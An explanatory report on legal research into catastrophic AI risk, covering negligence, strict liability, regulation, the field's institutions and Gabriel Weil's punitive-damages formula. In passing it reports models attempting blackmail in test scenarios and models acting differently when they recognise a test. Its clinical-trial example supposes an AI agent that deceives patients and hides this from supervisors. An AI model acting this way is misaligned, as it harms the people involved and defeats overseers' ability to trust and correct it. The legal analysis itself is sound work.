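# Legal research on catastrophic AI risk and the technical evidence it needs

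## How civil liability works and why catastrophe strains it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse. It includes existential risk, the chance that AI ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. Statutes can define these terms differently. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, quotes California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, whose definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, with no meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Legal research on the subject examines how law could lower these risks from advanced AI. Most of it is American and dates from 2023 or later.

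Much of this research concerns tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. It covers car crashes, botched operations and defective products, and it applies to new technologies without new legislation. In the United States it is mostly state law. Judges built most of it case by case, and legislatures have since added statutes. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that its central rule is a general duty on everyone to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. That duty applies to both an AI developer (the company that trains a model) and a deployer (the person or company that puts the model to use).

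### A negligence claim, element by element

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, illustrates it with a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road. Suppose the motorist hits a pedestrian on a crossing and breaks her leg. To win, the pedestrian must prove every element of the claim.

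The motorist must have owed her a duty of care, as motorists do to pedestrians and other drivers. The standard of care is the level of precaution that the duty requires. For a driver, it is what a reasonable person would do at the wheel. Doctors are held to a stricter standard, which is the care and prudence prevailing in the medical profession.

Breach is the failure to meet that standard. Looking at a phone while driving is a clear example. Where a precaution would have been expensive, courts may weigh its burden against the likelihood and size of the harm, a comparison called the Hand formula. Courts tend to focus on the conduct immediately surrounding the accident. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, observes that if he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed so large a vehicle or whether the trip was worth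 the danger to other people. This account is fair for driving but less reliable for products that companies sell. Ramakrishnan cites a Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company breaches its duty merely by marketing a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

Cause in fact requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and in negligence the relevant conduct is the breach. *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a teaching handout from Lewis & Clark Law School, describes a test that replaces what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done and checks whether the injury would still have happened. Suppose a driver who isn't watching the road hits a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked van two metres in front of the car. An attentive driver would have hit her too, so the claim fails even though the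 driver was careless. In limited circumstances, some courts instead accept proof that the breach was a "substantial factor" in the injury.

Proximate cause limits liability to the kinds of harm that were foreseeable from the conduct. If a driver looking at a phone crashes and breaks someone's leg, that injury is foreseeable. If the crash also delays a surgeon in traffic and a patient across town dies waiting, the driver's phone use is a cause in fact of the death, but a court would very probably not hold the driver liable for it. It is hard to predict how far foreseeability extends. Van der Merwe and colleagues call it "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and note that courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because it seems unfair to hold the defendant liable.

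Finally, the claimant must have suffered damage of a kind that courts recognise, such as physical injury or damage to property. Courts are warier of purely economic loss, so a café that lost a morning's trade because police closed the road would probably recover nothing.

The pedestrian must prove all this to the civil standard, "more likely than not", which is far lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. She normally recovers in full if the evidence shows a 51% chance that the phone caused the crash, and nothing if it shows a 49% chance. Judges decide questions of law, such as what duty the motorist owed, and juries usually decide questions of fact, such as whether he breached it. When a case depends on expert evidence, federal judges first examine the experts' qualifications and methods and can refuse to let them testify. This would apply to any scientist called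 to explain an AI model's behaviour.

### Strict liability and defective products

Strict liability is liability for harm even if the defendant took reasonable care. Weil's examples are a neighbour's pet tiger and a blasting crew's dynamite. Courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, and van der Merwe and colleagues list the factors: how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, whether the activity is socially valuable on balance, and whether it is common in the community. Courts seldom add new activities to this category. Under the Third Restatement, an influential summary of tort law that the American Law Institute publishes for judges, common usage is enough by itself to exclude an activity from strict liability. Driving therefore remains a matter of negligence, even though cars kill many people.

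The choice of rule affects behaviour as well as who pays. Ramakrishnan describes a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for an accident on the detour, since hardly any judge would let a jury treat the detour itself as careless. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident he causes, so he has a reason to consider whether the view is worth the added danger to pedestrians. Economists distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do, and strict liability affects both. Ramakrishnan stresses that it can also lead people to do too little of an activity whose benefits go largely to strangers, because they must still pay for all of its harms.

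Products liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm from defective products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), the decisive changes came in the 1960s, when the spread of strict liability made it much easier for injured people to recover damages. Under strict liability, the plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused her injury, but she doesn't have to show that the seller was careless. One justification is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than a customer can. From the 1980s, many states passed laws that limited what plaintiffs could recover.

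A product can be defective in three ways. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, a definition that The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* traces to the Third Restatement. A car that leaves the factory with a cracked brake line has one, even if every other car of that model is sound. A design defect is a flaw in the plans, so every car built from them shares it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they needed to know about.

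Liability for manufacturing defects is strict. For design defects, courts usually weigh the design's risks against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care. Dean Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional, attributes this risk-utility test to the 1998 products volume of the Third Restatement. Ramakrishnan also describes the test as close to negligence, for warnings as well as designs. Some courts use a stricter test for designs, based on how safe consumers expect the product to be.

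These categories matter for AI because a model's dangerous behaviour is rarely a fault in one copy. If a chatbot encourages a user's suicide, Ramakrishnan would look for the flaw in the whole product line, so any defect would be a design defect. A plaintiff who chose products liability to avoid arguing about carelessness could therefore end up arguing about something very similar. She would also have to persuade the court that software is a product, which is unsettled in most states.

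### What defendants pay, and why

Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's actual loss. A defendant who negligently does $3,000 of damage to someone's property owes the owner $3,000. Compensatory damages can also cover pain and suffering, where no bill shows the amount and juries have wide discretion. In exceptional cases, courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the plaintiff's loss and are meant to punish or deter. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil says that current law requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that the Constitution limits the ratio between punitive and compensatory damages.

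Tort law has two main aims, compensating people who have been injured and deterring harm, though the Congressional Research Service counts punishment as a third. Deterrence depends on what people expect to pay. A motorist who reads a text message while driving gets whatever benefit there is in reading it, but much of the danger falls on people outside the car. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. Liability makes the person who creates the cost pay for it. If a company's activity has a one in a thousand chance of doing $10 million of harm, and the company knows it would have to pay, its expected liability is $10,000. It then saves money by taking any precaution that removes the risk for less.

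That calculation assumes that someone can sue, that the company can pay, and that the cases reaching court reflect the risks the company took. These assumptions are tolerable for ordinary accidents.

### Where catastrophe strains the system

Nobody could sue over human extinction. Even a much smaller disaster could leave a country without working courts to hear survivors' claims. Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable" and also uses the term for losses too large for any company or insurer to cover. Uninsurable risk is the chance of any of these harms.

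In a catastrophe, companies would run out of money to pay damages long before the courts stopped working. US regulatory agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, according to the interviewer, Daniel Filan. At that rate, a million deaths come to $10 trillion. Tort awards for a death tend to be lower, but not by enough to matter here. Once damages exceed a developer's assets and insurance, the developer is judgment-proof, and a larger disaster would cost it nothing extra. Courts also sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they regard "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability as unfair or socially undesirable, as Van der Merwe and colleagues point out.

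The remaining difficulty is that the largest expected losses can come from events that have not happened. Weil imagines an AI system that could cause either of two disasters. The probability that it kills a million people is one in 10,000, and the probability that it wipes out humanity is one in a million. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 100 expected deaths from the first danger and, with about eight billion people alive, 8,000 from the second. With these hypothetical probabilities, nearly 99% of the expected loss comes from the less likely event. If neither disaster occurs, as is most likely, no one has an injury to sue over, and the developer owes nothing for taking the risk. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, the smaller harms that could easily have been much worse.

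Writers who disagree about AI liability in general agree on much of this. Ball worries that tort suits will hold back innovation, but he also thinks that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against such extreme risks, because managers tend to disregard potential costs that large.

### Regulation before harm, and the evidence it needs

Regulation acts earlier than liability. Police can fine a motorist for speeding on an empty road, whereas a pedestrian's lawsuit begins after the crash. For AI, van der Merwe and colleagues describe safety standards, officials to monitor compliance, and licences that companies would need before developing or deploying especially risky systems. A company that broke the rules could be fined, or in egregious cases prosecuted, even if nobody had been injured, so regulation can address harms that would leave nobody alive to sue.

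It also requires the government to know what to demand. Weil doubts that anyone in government or the laboratories yet knows which steps would make an advanced system safe, and he wants the law to leave companies to find out at their own expense. A blog post from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, adds that liability needs no prior agreement on how large the risk is, because damages depend on the injuries that plaintiffs actually suffer. This argument is persuasive for frequent, moderate harms, but much less so for a harm that could happen once, with no smaller cases before it.

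In practice the two overlap. Courts treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and they typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to escape liability. Legislatures can change these rules, and Congress can displace state tort law in a given field, which lawyers call preemption.

Both approaches depend on evidence about what a model might do, and much of that evidence comes from structured tests called evaluations. A capability evaluation, such as OpenAI's tests for biological risk, measures what a model can do. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were on the verge of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of its models had reached that threshold. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Researchers have placed models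 in artificial scenarios where blackmail was an option, and some models attempted it, though specialists dispute how much such experiments show about behaviour in real use.

In a lawsuit, a capability evaluation could help show how much harm a developer should have thought possible, and a propensity evaluation could help show whether the developer should have expected the model to act harmfully without instructions. Outsiders often cannot check either kind of evaluation. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) criticises many frontier AI laboratories for disclosing too little about their testing procedures, safety measures and governance.

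## How legal scholars came to study catastrophic AI risk

Legal scholars wrote about catastrophe well before they wrote about AI. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. The book weighs the costs and benefits of precautions against disasters that are very unlikely but could kill most or all of humanity. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, wrote *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) about how governments should treat small chances of terrible outcomes. Posner and Sunstein are the two most cited scholars in American legal academia. But Bliss observes in *Existential Advocacy* (2024) that neither connected these books to the literature on existential risk, which philosophers were building over the same years.

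Much of that literature came from Oxford. Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in a 2002 article, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. Ord put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at one in ten, his highest estimate for any single risk, but acknowledged that such numbers are highly speculative. Bostrom also argued that humanity cannot manage these risks by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from a mistake. This poses a difficulty for lawyers, because judges developed tort law in much this way, by responding to individual injuries.

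### The Legal Priorities Project

The first legal organisation to take up the philosophers' question began at Harvard Law School. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met there in 2019 and launched the Legal Priorities Project, which became a non-profit in 2020. Winter told the podcast Hear This Idea (2021) that the name reflected his view that legal scholars should choose their research questions deliberately and be "explicit about how and why". The project looked for the world's biggest problems, whether or not lawyers already worked on them, and asked what law could do about them. It concentrated on future generations, in keeping with longtermism, the view that people today should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well.

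Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, counted roughly twelve people at the group's internal meetings and called it the only legal organisation in the world focused on existential risk. In its first year, the group wrote a research agenda and ran summer fellowships for law students and young lawyers. In its second year, it turned to advising policymakers, mostly about AI. It then hired a Costa Rican human rights lawyer, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer to bring test cases, but this team soon moved towards advising on legislation.

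The project had also worked on pandemics and the design of institutions. It eventually decided AI was the most important legal problem of the time, dropped its other work, and became the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI. One of its teams now works on US policy, another on the EU's AI Act, and a third on longer-term ideas such as AI agents designed to obey the law. Its main offices are in Washington and Cambridge, England.

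Bliss's ethnography, a study based on observing a community from within, is the most detailed account of the people involved. For five months in 2021 and 2022, Bliss sat in on 59 of the project's online meetings. Over three years he also interviewed 53 people, some from the project and others from organisations working on existential risk through law or politics.

Most public interest lawyers start with a cause or a client, but the advocates Bliss met claimed to start by comparing possible causes. They considered how important and neglected each one was and how much progress they could expect to make. They then worked backwards from the chosen goal to the tactics most likely to achieve it, even if those tactics needed little legal expertise. This approach came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to work out how to do the most good. Such a systematic approach is unusual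 among lawyers. Bliss cites a 2008 survey in which only 14% of public interest law organisations had extensive formal procedures for making decisions. None of the advocates thought the world was highly likely to end soon, but they thought even a modest chance of so large a harm justified the work.

The same habits made them reluctant to seek a mass following. Lawyers for marriage equality had combined lawsuits with local campaigns to win over the public, but many of Bliss's subjects worried that "going broad" would politicise existential risk and weaken their own reasoning. Critics outside the movement complained that it drew attention away from existing injustice and suffering. Their criticism grew louder in late 2022 after the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor later convicted of fraud.

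An ethnography can show how a group reasons but not whether its work reduces any risk. Bliss also began as an outside observer but came to join the group's strategy discussions. He acknowledges that his warm relations with the group probably colour some of his interpretations. He is now a senior research affiliate there, according to LawAI's *Prof John Bliss*.

### What legal academics thought

Martínez and Winter surveyed 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking and common-law world to find out whether others in their field shared their concern. Riley Harris, who summarised the results, reports that 88.6% were professors and 80.4% were at least somewhat liberal. In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Martínez and Winter explain that the main questions asked respondents to rate from 0 to 100 how far their country's legal system protected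 the welfare of various groups, and how far it should. For people living in the far future, the desired score was roughly two and a half to three times the current one.

They also asked whether there were feasible, predictable ways for law to influence the future. Of the respondents, 74.5% agreed that there were for a future at least 100 years away, and 40.9% agreed for one at least 1,000 years away. A companion survey of more than 1,000 American adults found a similar gap between current and desired protection. *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (Martínez and Winter, 2023) draws on several empirical studies to conclude that legal experts and laypeople widely endorse more legal protection for the long-term future, whatever their gender, culture or politics.

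The academics were less positive about AI. In figures published by the Environmental Law Institute, 56% agreed that law had feasible, predictable ways to influence the long-term future with regard to AI, the lowest share for any of the seven topics. The figure was 84% for climate change, 66% for nuclear war and 65% for biological risks. When asked about areas of law, 73% agreed that tort law had such ways to influence the future on a scale of a century, and 33% on a scale of a millennium. Environmental law had the highest agreement on both timescales.

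These numbers show sympathy more than conviction, because the survey counted people who agreed only "somewhat" as agreeing, and agreeing did not commit anyone to a particular law or its cost. The researchers were also founders of an organisation that promoted the idea. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the 56% figure for AI is a poor guide to what law professors think in 2026.

A reader of the Verfassungsblog post raised the more basic objection that legislators can write little more than mission statements unless they can say what would violate a duty of "securing the future". Bliss, however, cites a 2021 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a national climate law, partly because of a special duty of care towards future generations. The German judges could draw on decades of climate measurements and on numerical emissions targets, but a court asked to protect future generations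 from AI would have no measurements or targets as settled as those.

### The 2023 workshop and its agenda

In 2023 the subject began to attract law professors with no particular interest in the far future. That May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bliss notes that the three most cited AI researchers signed it. In August more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center to discuss what law could contribute. The group included experts in constitutional, contract and administrative law.

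Eight legal scholars published the results in March 2024 in *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024). They report that the group agreed that AI would affect the whole of society, that it could cause large-scale harm, and that lawyers had a distinctive part to play in preventing that harm. By harm they meant harm to "human life, limb, and freedom", which includes mass surveillance and totalitarianism as well as biological attacks, so their concern includes catastrophic AI risk but is broader. They also announced the Center for Law & AI Risk (CLAIR), where scholars could discuss drafts. The Center for AI Safety offered computing power to legal scholars whose research needed it.

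Arbel and colleagues argue for involving lawyers because they see AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, as "another iteration of the principal-agent problem", which is familiar to any lawyer who has drafted a contract. A homeowner (the principal) hires a builder (the agent) to put in a new bathroom. She can't watch him all day, and no contract covers every decision he will make, so he may use cheap pipes behind the tiles. Lawyers have many ways of dealing with this, including inspections, staged payments, duties of loyalty and the threat of a lawsuit. A developer training an AI model is in a similar position, because it can't spell out everything it wants or check everything the model does.

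The comparison works well for incomplete instructions but is weaker on remedies. Most of contract law depends on the builder wanting to be paid and to stay out of court. An AI system has no savings to lose, and a threat of damages may not influence it at all. The agenda's open questions include what research on incomplete contracts can teach about reward hacking (where a system scores well without doing the task properly) and whether some autonomous systems should themselves be liable, as corporations are.

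The agenda contains 64 questions, ten of them general and the rest arranged under 11 headings. The examples below, in simplified wording, illustrate the range.

| Area | Example from the agenda |
|---|---|
| International law | Could agreements between countries slow an AI race? |
| Constitutional law | If the government shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, would it have to compensate the owner? |
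| Antitrust law | Would companies break competition law by agreeing to pause development? |
| Private law | Who should be liable when an AI system with no human user causes harm? |
| Criminal law | How far can the government investigate a laboratory that it suspects of dangerous development? |
| Tax law | Which tax incentives would encourage safety research? |
| Intellectual property | How much trade secrecy should AI laboratories have? |
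| Corporate law | How does limited liability affect the release of dangerous systems? |

Only six of the 64 questions fall under private law, which includes tort. Suing AI companies was a small part of the original programme, which was broader than the later literature on tort suggests. Some of the questions require technical researchers as much as lawyers. One of the general questions, for example, is how to design audits for systems that may be inscrutable and even deceitful.

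### How one lawyer entered the field

Gabriel Weil came to AI from climate policy. He worked for the Climate Leadership Council and the White House Council on Environmental Quality before becoming a law professor at Touro University, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Gabriel Weil*. In the AXRP interview, Weil says he had known about AI risk for more than a decade but thought of it as a technical problem with no obvious role for a lawyer.

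That changed in the summer of 2023, when he joined a fellowship called PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems). It paired each of its 15 to 20 fellows, mostly from philosophy, economics and other social sciences, with a mentor. Weil was the only lawyer. His mentor, Alan Chan of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, helped him with the technical side. The fellows spent the second half of the summer working together in Prague. Weil's project became the proposal for punitive damages after near misses.

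Weil had less new law to learn than this history suggests. He already taught tort law. A carbon tax charges polluters for the harm they do to other people, and he wanted liability to do the same to AI developers. He told AXRP that much of what he wants to change is wrong with tort law in general, and he could in principle have written the paper without mentioning AI. He needed a technical mentor to help him understand the AI systems themselves.

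Weil hopes to persuade other scholars first, so that lawyers who bring AI cases will have articles to cite to judges. A text from the American Law Institute would be a stronger authority, since judges have relied on its Restatements for generations.

### The American Law Institute's project

The mainstream legal profession became involved in October 2024. The American Law Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced that its Council had approved a project led by Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University. Geistfeld said there were not yet enough court decisions on AI for a Restatement. The first cases mostly concerned copyright and privacy. The Institute therefore chose to write Principles, which mainly advise legislatures, agencies and companies, though courts can use them where an area of law is very new.

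The project covers bodily injury and property damage. It leaves out defamation, privacy and copyright, which have their own Restatement projects. Geistfeld listed several features of AI that would make existing doctrine hard to apply, including opaque decisions, increasing autonomy, and long supply chains in which one company trains a model and others build on it. Neither he nor the Institute's director, Diane Wood, mentioned catastrophe in the announcement. The project's scope does not rule out the worst cases, since a disaster that killed a million people would still involve bodily injury. But the project addresses responsibility for harm that AI has already caused, rather than risks that have not yet hurt anyone.

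Ketan Ramakrishnan, who knows the specialist literature on frontier AI well, later joined Geistfeld as the second reporter, the Institute's term for the scholars who write its drafts. The American Law Institute's project page lists about 50 advisers, including federal and state judges, tort professors, practising lawyers, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Developers can therefore comment on drafts of a text that could affect their liability, but advisers have no further role, and the Institute's Council and members must approve the final version. Of the eight people who wrote the 2024 agenda, only Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University is an adviser.

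Articles on The ALI Adviser, the Institute's blog about its projects, hint at where the drafting might go, though they do not represent the Institute's position. In one, Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for holding developers liable. Another argues that the usual case for strict liability leaves out how much strict liability would add to the cost of compensating people through insurance. The blog has also published an article on AI agents that follow the law, an idea that LawAI had been developing. In early December 2026 the project was still in progress, and only members and participants could read its working documents.

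### More lawyers than engineers

By 2025, lawyers in private practice were also interested. AI-Plans, a group that runs AI safety events, organised an AI Safety Law-a-thon for 25 and 26 October 2025, online and at the London Initiative for Safe AI. The event paired lawyers with technical researchers and asked them to prepare a risk assessment for an imagined counter-suit against a large AI developer.

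The imagined dispute was over whether a fault came from the developer's model or from the product that another company had built on it. The researchers were to find problems that the second company could not reasonably have detected. For example, a model might have learned a goal that matched its training but caused the wrong behaviour elsewhere, or it might behave differently when it recognised a test. The researchers would explain these problems in plain language, and the lawyers would learn which of the developer's records to demand, such as logs of attempts to make the model misbehave.

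Within about two days of the launch, more than 45 lawyers had signed up. The organisers had expected mostly law students but got senior lawyers from established firms. They were still looking for at least 40 technical researchers, even though researchers could attend for free. These figures cover early registrations for a single event, not final attendance. Still, the event was short of people who understood the models, and a court would need such people as expert witnesses.

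### A small and closely connected field

There is no good count of the scholars who work on law and catastrophic AI risk. The available figures cover particular meetings and organisations, and suggest a core of a few dozen people. Arbel and colleagues described their agenda as the work of "a small group of legal scholars who came together at a single meeting". Bliss interviewed 53 people from a wider circle, but some were political advocates or worked on other existential risks.

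Output has grown faster than one would expect from those numbers. LawAI lists six publications for February 2026 alone, including articles on AI auditing, on companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause, and on how to count AI agents when assigning liability.

The same names recur across the institutions. Winter directs LawAI. Weil is a non-resident senior fellow there, sits on the board of PIBBSS, and joined the board of the Center for AI Policy in January 2025. Yonathan Arbel, the first author of the 2024 agenda, co-directs CLAIR, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Yonathan Arbel*. He also heads a safety-focused AI programme at Alabama. The University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Legal Studies* lists an article on regulating AI that he wrote with Matthew Tokson, who also co-wrote the agenda. Seven of the agenda's eight authors worked at American universities, and Noam Kolt was in Jerusalem.

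These close ties make it easy to exchange drafts and find collaborators, but they also mean that several papers reaching the same conclusion may reflect one conversation rather than several independent judgements. The field does have contact with other legal scholars. Weil, Arbel, Peter Salib and Kevin Frazier are among at least 40 participants listed for the *Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence*, an annual meeting on law and AI in general. Many of their colleagues there work on other parts of the law and have no prior commitment to the idea that AI could be catastrophic, so they are well placed to test the four scholars' arguments.

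## The case for making liability the main instrument

Gabriel Weil wants lawsuits to be the main way to make advanced AI safe, with regulation covering what they miss. He listed the legal changes this would take in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and argued for putting liability first in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Both papers start from the difference between what a company stands to lose from a risk and what everyone else stands to lose.

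In his AXRP interview, Weil imagines a developer whose system has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The developer's expected profit is $50 billion. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, so a one in a million chance of it has an expected cost of $80 billion. The system is therefore a good bet for the developer even though its expected harm to the world exceeds its expected profit. The developer's owners would die too, but their deaths are a tiny part of that harm. Weil wants the owners to be as cautious as they would be if they owned the world.

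### The three parts of the proposal

Weil's proposal combines strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks, according to a Harvard event notice (2026) for Weil's February talk.

Strict liability comes first because Weil expects most negligence claims to fail. The victim has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken and show that it would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody knows how to make these systems safe. Before GPT-5 came out, Weil imagined OpenAI releasing it after all the standard training and safety tests, and someone then getting past its safeguards to run a massive internet scam. He thought OpenAI would probably escape liability, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold. A court would look for a missed precaution and would be unlikely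 to consider whether OpenAI should have released the model at all. The Pennsylvania drug decision that Ramakrishnan cites suggests some courts would consider that question, so Weil may be too pessimistic about negligence.

Weil's alternative is to treat the training and deployment of models with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals as abnormally dangerous, like blasting. He thinks existing doctrine allows this, but he doesn't expect courts to do it unless someone persuades them that the danger is real. Much would depend on how a judge described the activity, because using AI is far too common to qualify, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models.

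Strict liability could also apply to several companies at once. Suppose one company trains a model, a second adapts it to a task and a third sells the result. If all three steps were abnormally dangerous, a victim could sue all three. In most states she could collect the whole award from any one of them, and that company could then recover the others' shares.

The insurance requirement is aimed at developers who don't believe in the danger. A company whose managers think catastrophe is impossible won't spend much to avoid being held liable for one. But it would still have to find an insurer willing to cover its model at a price it could afford, and insurers lose money when they underestimate risks. Weil prefers this to a licence that an official grants or refuses, because the price of the policy would reflect how dangerous the model seemed to the insurer. Only a legislature could impose the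 requirement.

The punitive damages for near misses are the most unusual part. The company would pay for both the injury and the larger risk it had taken.

By October 2026 Weil, now at the University of Houston, was applying the argument to AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports his warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable". The main US hacking statute, for instance, requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting by itself. Later that month, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil called for changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct as well as for catastrophic risks.

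### Why not write the rules first?

A regulator has to set rules for companies before anything has gone wrong. Weil thinks a regulator would make some rules too strict and others too lax, because the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. A jury has more evidence, because it decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way.

Weil also thinks rules give companies little reason to look for better methods, because an agency can require a known safety practice but can't easily require a company to invent one. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would profit from any invention that reduced the harm by more than the invention cost. In some cases the cheapest precaution would be to wait. His example is a company that delays a release for six months until researchers have better tools for examining what happens inside a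 model. He acknowledges that only strict liability creates this incentive, since a company can meet the negligence standard by following established practice.

Weil contrasts AI with nuclear power. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so a regulator can write the requirements and enforce them. Weil believes no set of rules would guarantee safety for AI of unlimited capability, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level.

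One objection is that juries would struggle too, since they would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil answers that regulators need the same estimate, at least implicitly, to decide how strict to be, and must also work out which precautions would help. This argument is persuasive for detailed rules, but less so for a simple one, such as a requirement to report serious incidents, which a regulator could justify without a precise estimate of the risk.

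The other common objection is that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage a project only when the expected harm approached the expected benefit, which is when society should want caution. That leaves Ramakrishnan's point that many of AI's benefits may go to people who never pay the developer. Weil would address this with grants, tax credits and prizes for the most useful work, which would help only if governments funded them. He argues that excusing every developer from liability for part of the harm it causes would be a badly aimed subsidy, because it would help careless companies most.

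### Why not a tax?

A carbon tax, which Weil used to campaign for, suits climate change because every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, whoever emits it, and governments can count the tonnes. Lawsuits are a poor fit because a farmer who loses a crop to drought can't show that any one power station caused the drought, and would have to sue nearly everyone in the world.

Weil thinks that an injury caused by AI, unlike harm from carbon emissions, can usually be traced to a specific system and the company behind it. But AI risk has no unit to tax like the tonne of carbon dioxide. A tax on model size would charge two models of the same size equally, even though one could be much riskier because its developer tested it less carefully. If officials could measure the danger accurately at release, they could forbid the models that were too dangerous instead of taxing them.

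AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money and time it takes to build a system that does what people intend. Weil describes liability as a "misalignment tax" and hopes it would be larger than the alignment tax.

### Hanson's checklist

The closest forerunner of the proposal is a blog post on "foom liability" by the economist Robin Hanson. "Foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway increase in an AI's abilities. Hanson also suggested punitive damages for smaller accidents, but he would calculate them from a checklist of warning signs. As Weil describes the formula, the award grows exponentially with the number of signs present. If each sign tripled the damages, for example, an accident with two signs would lead to damages of nine times the ordinary amount, and one with five signs to 243 times.

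Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts that it would. Many of the signs are matters of degree, so a jury would have to decide whether a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving" counted. He also sees no good reason to give every sign the same weight. His own formula is meant to measure the risk directly, but it uses quantities that are much harder to estimate. He accepts that a cruder formula might be better if juries could apply it reliably, and a legislature could write one into a statute.

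### The formula

Weil's main example is an AI agent that a company uses to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The agent can't recruit enough patients honestly. It deceives or pressures people into taking part instead of reporting the problem, and hides what it did from its supervisors. Some patients become seriously ill and sue.

The agent was clearly not doing what the company wanted, but the failure was discovered while the harm was still limited. The agent's only goal may have been to finish the trial. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do something much worse, and Weil doubts that the company could have been confident beforehand which kind it had. He therefore wants the company to pay for the risk it took in deploying the agent.

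In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post addressed to those researchers, Weil gives a formula for one plaintiff's share of the punitive damages:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

The table defines the terms and gives illustrative values for a patient whose injuries come to $2 million.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for this plaintiff | To be calculated |
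| N | Expected uninsurable harm from the company's conduct | $80 billion |
| CP | This plaintiff's compensatory damages | $2 million |
| CT | Total expected harm of the kind courts can compensate | $100 million |
| EP | Elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury | 0.6 |
| EA | Average elasticity across all the compensable harms | 0.4 |

N is the $80 billion from the start of this section, a one in a million chance of losing eight billion lives at $10 million each. It depends on what a reasonable person would have estimated when the company trained or deployed the system, using the information the company had or should have had. The jury must assess the risk as of that date, though the later accident can help show what the company should have known.

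Elasticity measures how much precautions against one harm would also reduce another. If a precaution that halved the expected harm to this patient also halved the uninsurable risk, the elasticity would be 1. Here it is 0.6, so the same precaution would cut the uninsurable risk by 30%. The average of 0.4 is lower because the system also caused everyday harms, such as billing mistakes, and preventing those would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Dividing 0.6 by 0.4 gives a relative elasticity of 1.5.

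The patient suffered 2% of the total compensable harm, and 2% of $80 billion is $1.6 billion. Multiplying by 1.5 gives S = $2.4 billion, in addition to the $2 million for her injuries.

The formula is meant to make the company pay N exactly once, however many people sue. Adding up the awards to all the plaintiffs gives:

Sum of S = N × [sum of (CP × EP)] / (CT × EA)

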